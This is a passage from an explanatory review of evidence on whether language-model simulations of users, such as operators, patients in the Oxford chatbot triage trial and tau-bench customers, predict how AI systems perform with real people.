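Predicting real operators' behaviour requires accurate numbers, such as the share of wrong recommendations they will accept. None of the experiments described here tested such a prediction on real operators. Even so, Volkova and colleagues describe their framework as immediately applicable and say it lets commanders optimise teams before deployment. For example, they say a team keeps 80% of its effectiveness with one low-competence member but gets rapidly worse with two. None of the paper's results show where these figures come from.

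Almutairi and colleagues, including Volkova, make a more cautious claim, which the evidence supports much better. They describe VirT-Lab as a sandbox that complements experiments with people, and say users should treat its results as exploratory, not as definitive predictions.

### Stereotypes

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received personality profiles and then took a personality test. The scores matched the assigned traits, with large effects for all five traits. This shows that the models followed their instructions, but a model told that someone is agreeable may still produce a caricature who agrees with everything. A real agreeable person can be stubborn about a salary or short-tempered after a long shift.

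Some EMHAT profiles make the problem worse by including the behaviour under study. Volkova and colleagues describe the member with low skill and little interest in the team as performing tasks poorly and communicating ineffectively. If the language model received that description, researchers would learn nothing new about real teams from the model's poor communication.

Users can easily mistake stereotyped behaviour for realism. One participant in the VirT-Lab study was satisfied that the simulated people's personalities came through because one gave long, agreeable answers and another gave short ones, as specified. Other participants noticed that the simulated people's explanations in interviews didn't always match their actions.

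Cohen and colleagues accept that instructions alone may not capture the complexity of personality. They cite research in which training a model on records of real behaviour made it more accurate. Such training seems a better solution than a longer description, though testers would first need records of people doing a similar job.

### Too little variation

Simulated people can also be too similar to one another. Nguyen and colleagues found that their simulated people tended towards normal, socially acceptable behaviour, which made difficult or disruptive teammates hard to simulate. They partly blame the safety restrictions that companies build into language models. Researchers at USC ICT, an institute that simulates crowds in emergencies, similarly report in *ICT Research Presentation at EMNLP 2025* that simulated people often cooperate too much and react wrongly to uncertainty. They add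 that a group can behave unrealistically even when each member seems reasonable.

The rate of rare failures depends on the spread of operators' response times as well as the average, as it does with drivers' takeover times. Suppose real operators take 20 seconds on average to notice an AI's mistake, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the mission fails if they take more than 30. If the times follow a normal distribution, about one operator in 44 is too slow. If simulated operators have the same average but half the standard deviation, only about one in 32,000 is too slow.

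Volkova and colleagues try to vary their simulated operators by drawing personality scores from a realistic distribution. This helps only if different scores lead to realistically different behaviour. To check this, testers would have to compare the spread of the simulated operators' reaction times, messages and decisions with the spread among real people.

### When the person and the AI share a model

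In the simulations by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-4o played both the simulated person and the AI. Two copies of a model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so the simulated person fails to catch the AI's mistake. They may also understand each other's phrasing unusually well, which would make the AI seem easier to work with than it is. Because the first effect makes the simulated team look worse than a real one and the second makes it look better, testers can't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

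Cohen and colleagues list their use of a single family of models as a limitation. They add that early comparisons suggest several effects, particularly those of personality, go in the same direction with other models. This is reassuring about those effects, but a result could repeat with a second model and still depend on using the same model for both the simulated person and the AI.

Testers could measure the problem by mixing models. In a hypothetical experiment, teams succeed in this share of missions:

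| | Simulated person uses model A | Simulated person uses model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses model A | 90% | 78% |
| AI uses model B | 74% | 86% |

Teams that share a model succeed 88% of the time on average, compared with 76% for mixed teams. Each model plays each part equally often in both averages, so the 12-point gap can't be explained simply by one model being a better teammate. A tester who saw only the 90% result would probably overestimate how well the AI works with people.

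Using different models reduces the problem but may not remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If both models have learned the same mistaken rule for treating an injury, they will both follow it, whereas a real medic would be more likely to object.

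## Medical chatbots: simulated users compared with real people

Cohen and colleagues ran the same conversations with simulated and real people and used a language model to score the results. An Oxford-led medical trial allows a more reliable comparison, because doctors had decided the right answers in advance. The trial tested whether chatbots help members of the public work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. After testing real people, the Oxford-led researchers repeated the experiment with simulated patients.

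### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues report the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. A first version of the paper appeared in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

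The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which produced 600 responses per group. For each scenario they chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. An answer about conditions counted as right if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

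The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, this ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. People therefore seem to have done worse at naming conditions with the chatbots than they would have with an ordinary web search.

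The models' scores on exam questions would not have predicted how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from a widely used medical test for language models, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

### Where the conversations went wrong

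The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model given the whole scenario | During the conversation with a user | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone but highest in conversation with users. Its lead in conversation could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that the model that scores best alone is also the best with users.

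Much of the drop between the first two columns came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain.

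Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the omitted detail probably contributed, as did the chatbot's failure to ask about it.

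The models made mistakes too. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. Another chatbot focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Some users noticed such errors and redirected the conversation.

Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, at least half of users seem to have left it out of their final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at recognising the right ones than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

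### How the simulated patients did

Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to play every simulated patient, with instructions adapted from earlier medical research. GPT-4o received the scenario, the same two questions, and instructions to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It then exchanged messages with one of the three chatbots until it answered the questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

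| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the fall from the models' own score for identifying conditions, but no fall for choosing the level of care. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that conversation did not harm the choice of care, when real users scored at least 12 points below the models on that decision.

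The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot disagreed with one another much more often.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients could show which scenarios real users would find hard, which is possible even if the simulation gets the average accuracy wrong. They plotted real users' accuracy in each scenario against simulated patients' accuracy and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together point for point. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only the first was clearly above zero. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not predict which scenarios real users would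 find hard.

The slopes for the level of care probably understate the match between simulated and real scores, because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. If real scores varied half as widely, even a perfect correlation would give a slope of only 0.5. This doesn't explain the slopes for conditions, which were zero or below. But each line is based on ten scenarios, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

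Developers often check simulated patients in a way that would miss all this. *ProMed* (2025), which trains medical chatbots to ask questions, calls its simulated patients reliable because their replies address the doctor's question and agree with the facts of the case. These checks are sensible, but a real user who answers a question about pain without saying where it hurts would do badly on them, and users like that caused much of the trouble in the Oxford trial. A simulator can therefore score well because it lacks the faults that a chatbot most needs to handle.

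The same problem affects some impressive results. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.10% accuracy in following medical flowcharts over 37,200 simulated tests. This is good evidence that the software can follow a flowchart when the answers resemble the simulated ones, but readers can infer little from it about how often patients would reach the right care.

### Simulated customers

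Bean and colleagues tested only one simulated patient, with one set of instructions and a model from 2024, so a different simulator might have done better. Researchers have since compared many more simulators with people, but in customer service rather than medicine. They used tau-bench, a popular test of AI agents (programs that can take actions such as changing a booking). In this test, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent has to help within the company's rules, and software checks whether the company's database is correct at the end.

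Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer testing with one of those would expect the agent to fail in 22% of tasks, but it failed in 36% with real people.

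Simulated customers made the job easier partly by giving all their information at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated one supplies a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Real and simulated customers also wrote differently. The table shows the share of customer messages with each feature. The figures are approximate because software counted the features by matching words and patterns.

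| Feature of the message | Real people | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 72.4, hardly more than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

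People also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's software had marked as failures. Either verdict can be wrong, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and the software can reject a good solution. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap between real and simulated customers, since both had the same tasks and agent.

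Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can lead to both underestimates and overestimates of how often an agent succeeds with real people. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks based on five earlier runs of each with a simulated customer, taking three tasks at each level from zero successes to five. Average success with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design, and with Americans it was 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs.

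Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. Choosing tasks by their scores in a few runs makes the hardest ones seem harder than they are and the easiest ones easier.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between real and simulated success rates, averaged across levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Chance in the selection of the 18 tasks can't explain these differences, because both groups drew from the same set. A single simulated customer can't match both groups, and this one was closer to the speakers of Standard American English, whom the agent already served better.

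The choice of simulator also affects comparisons between agents. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two companies test their agents with different simulated customers, a nine-point lead may therefore be due entirely to the simulators.

Simulated users can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with real ones. These percentages are rough because the samples are small. They also depend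 partly on how blame is defined, since a better agent might have asked for the information the customer left out.

Both comparisons used the original tau-bench. A 2025 successor, tau²-bench, also gives the simulated user controls to operate, so a simulator has to imitate what people do as well as what they write.

### Making simulated users more realistic

One obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how real people differ from it. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, giving GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. Some features moved closer to those of real people, but others moved further away. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in task success grew from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues rightly treat this as a small first attempt and don't rule out that better instructions could work. Seshadri and colleagues got better results by telling simulated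 customers to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups that the simulator had matched worst.

Special training hasn't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people, and these scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role rather than to greater realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

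Another approach is to give the simulator examples of what people have written. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did this for people who consult an AI assistant while playing the board game Othello. Its simulated players ran on models from several companies and were given varied personal profiles and 14 examples of human messages. Like people, they tended to get a correct answer when they asked the assistant for a solution, but they did not reproduce what happens when people think aloud. They also named exact squares on the board more often than people did, much as simulated customers supplied their order numbers.

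Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare many agents using simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each area, and report whether the agents still rank in the same order. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it. Developers could realistically afford this, but medicine would need new human data, because Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations.

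### Volunteers, patients and newer models

The Oxford participants received £2.25 each to imagine having symptoms they had read about. Ethan Goh of Stanford University, quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, points out that people may behave differently when asking about their own health. Real patients might leave out less because they know where it hurts, or more because nobody has written them a list of symptoms and some will be frightened or in pain. The control group also imagined their symptoms, so this objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the finding that chatbots gave no advantage.

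OpenAI told CNA that it has phased out the model used in the trial and, citing its own data, that its current models are significantly better at health questions. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers replies that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

The published evidence on newer models is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 written cases. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that only a few models ever recommended self-care, though this was the right answer in 13 cases. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that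 people could have managed at home. These tests also used written cases, and the Oxford trial gives good reason not to assume that patients using the models would decide as well, or as badly, as the models did.

Better models might help by asking better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after somebody has turned a vague complaint into a clear description. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper therefore tests whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* similarly treats a request for missing information as the correct response when a message is too vague.

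Asking users good questions would address only part of the loss in the Oxford trial. Suppose it raised the share of conversations that mention a relevant condition from about 69% to 95%, the level the models reached alone. If users still adopted only half of these suggestions, about 48% of users would name a relevant condition, roughly the estimate for people using a search engine. To clearly outperform a search engine, a chatbot would also have to make its best suggestion stand out, for example by offering fewer wrong alternatives.

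Newer studies with real patients address some of these objections. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which a chatbot questioned patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Because doctors were watching, the study also couldn't show what patients would decide alone.

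There are much larger records of people using such tools at home. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions on a public symptom-checking website in 2025, where users could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a chatbot. The records include the care people said they intended to seek. They can't show which tool gives better results, because different kinds of people may have chosen each one.

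Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, conclude that neither written cases nor patients recruited at clinics are enough to establish accuracy. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use as illnesses arise at home. Such a study would be slow, and because most of the symptoms would be minor, researchers would need a great many participants to learn anything about emergencies. Scenarios remain the practical way to test emergencies, since researchers can't ethically leave someone with a suspected brain bleed to rely on a chatbot.

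### Retinal screening in Thailand

Even a good simulation of the user can leave out workplace conditions that affect how well a system works. The retinal-screening system that had problems in Thai clinics is an example. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that social and physical conditions there affected the system's accuracy, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

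A simulated nurse would have revealed these problems only if the programmers had known to include them. If a simulation uses only clear photographs, it can't show what happens in a clinic where nurses struggle to take them. Beede, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, argues that developers should study a system in real clinics before they deploy it widely.
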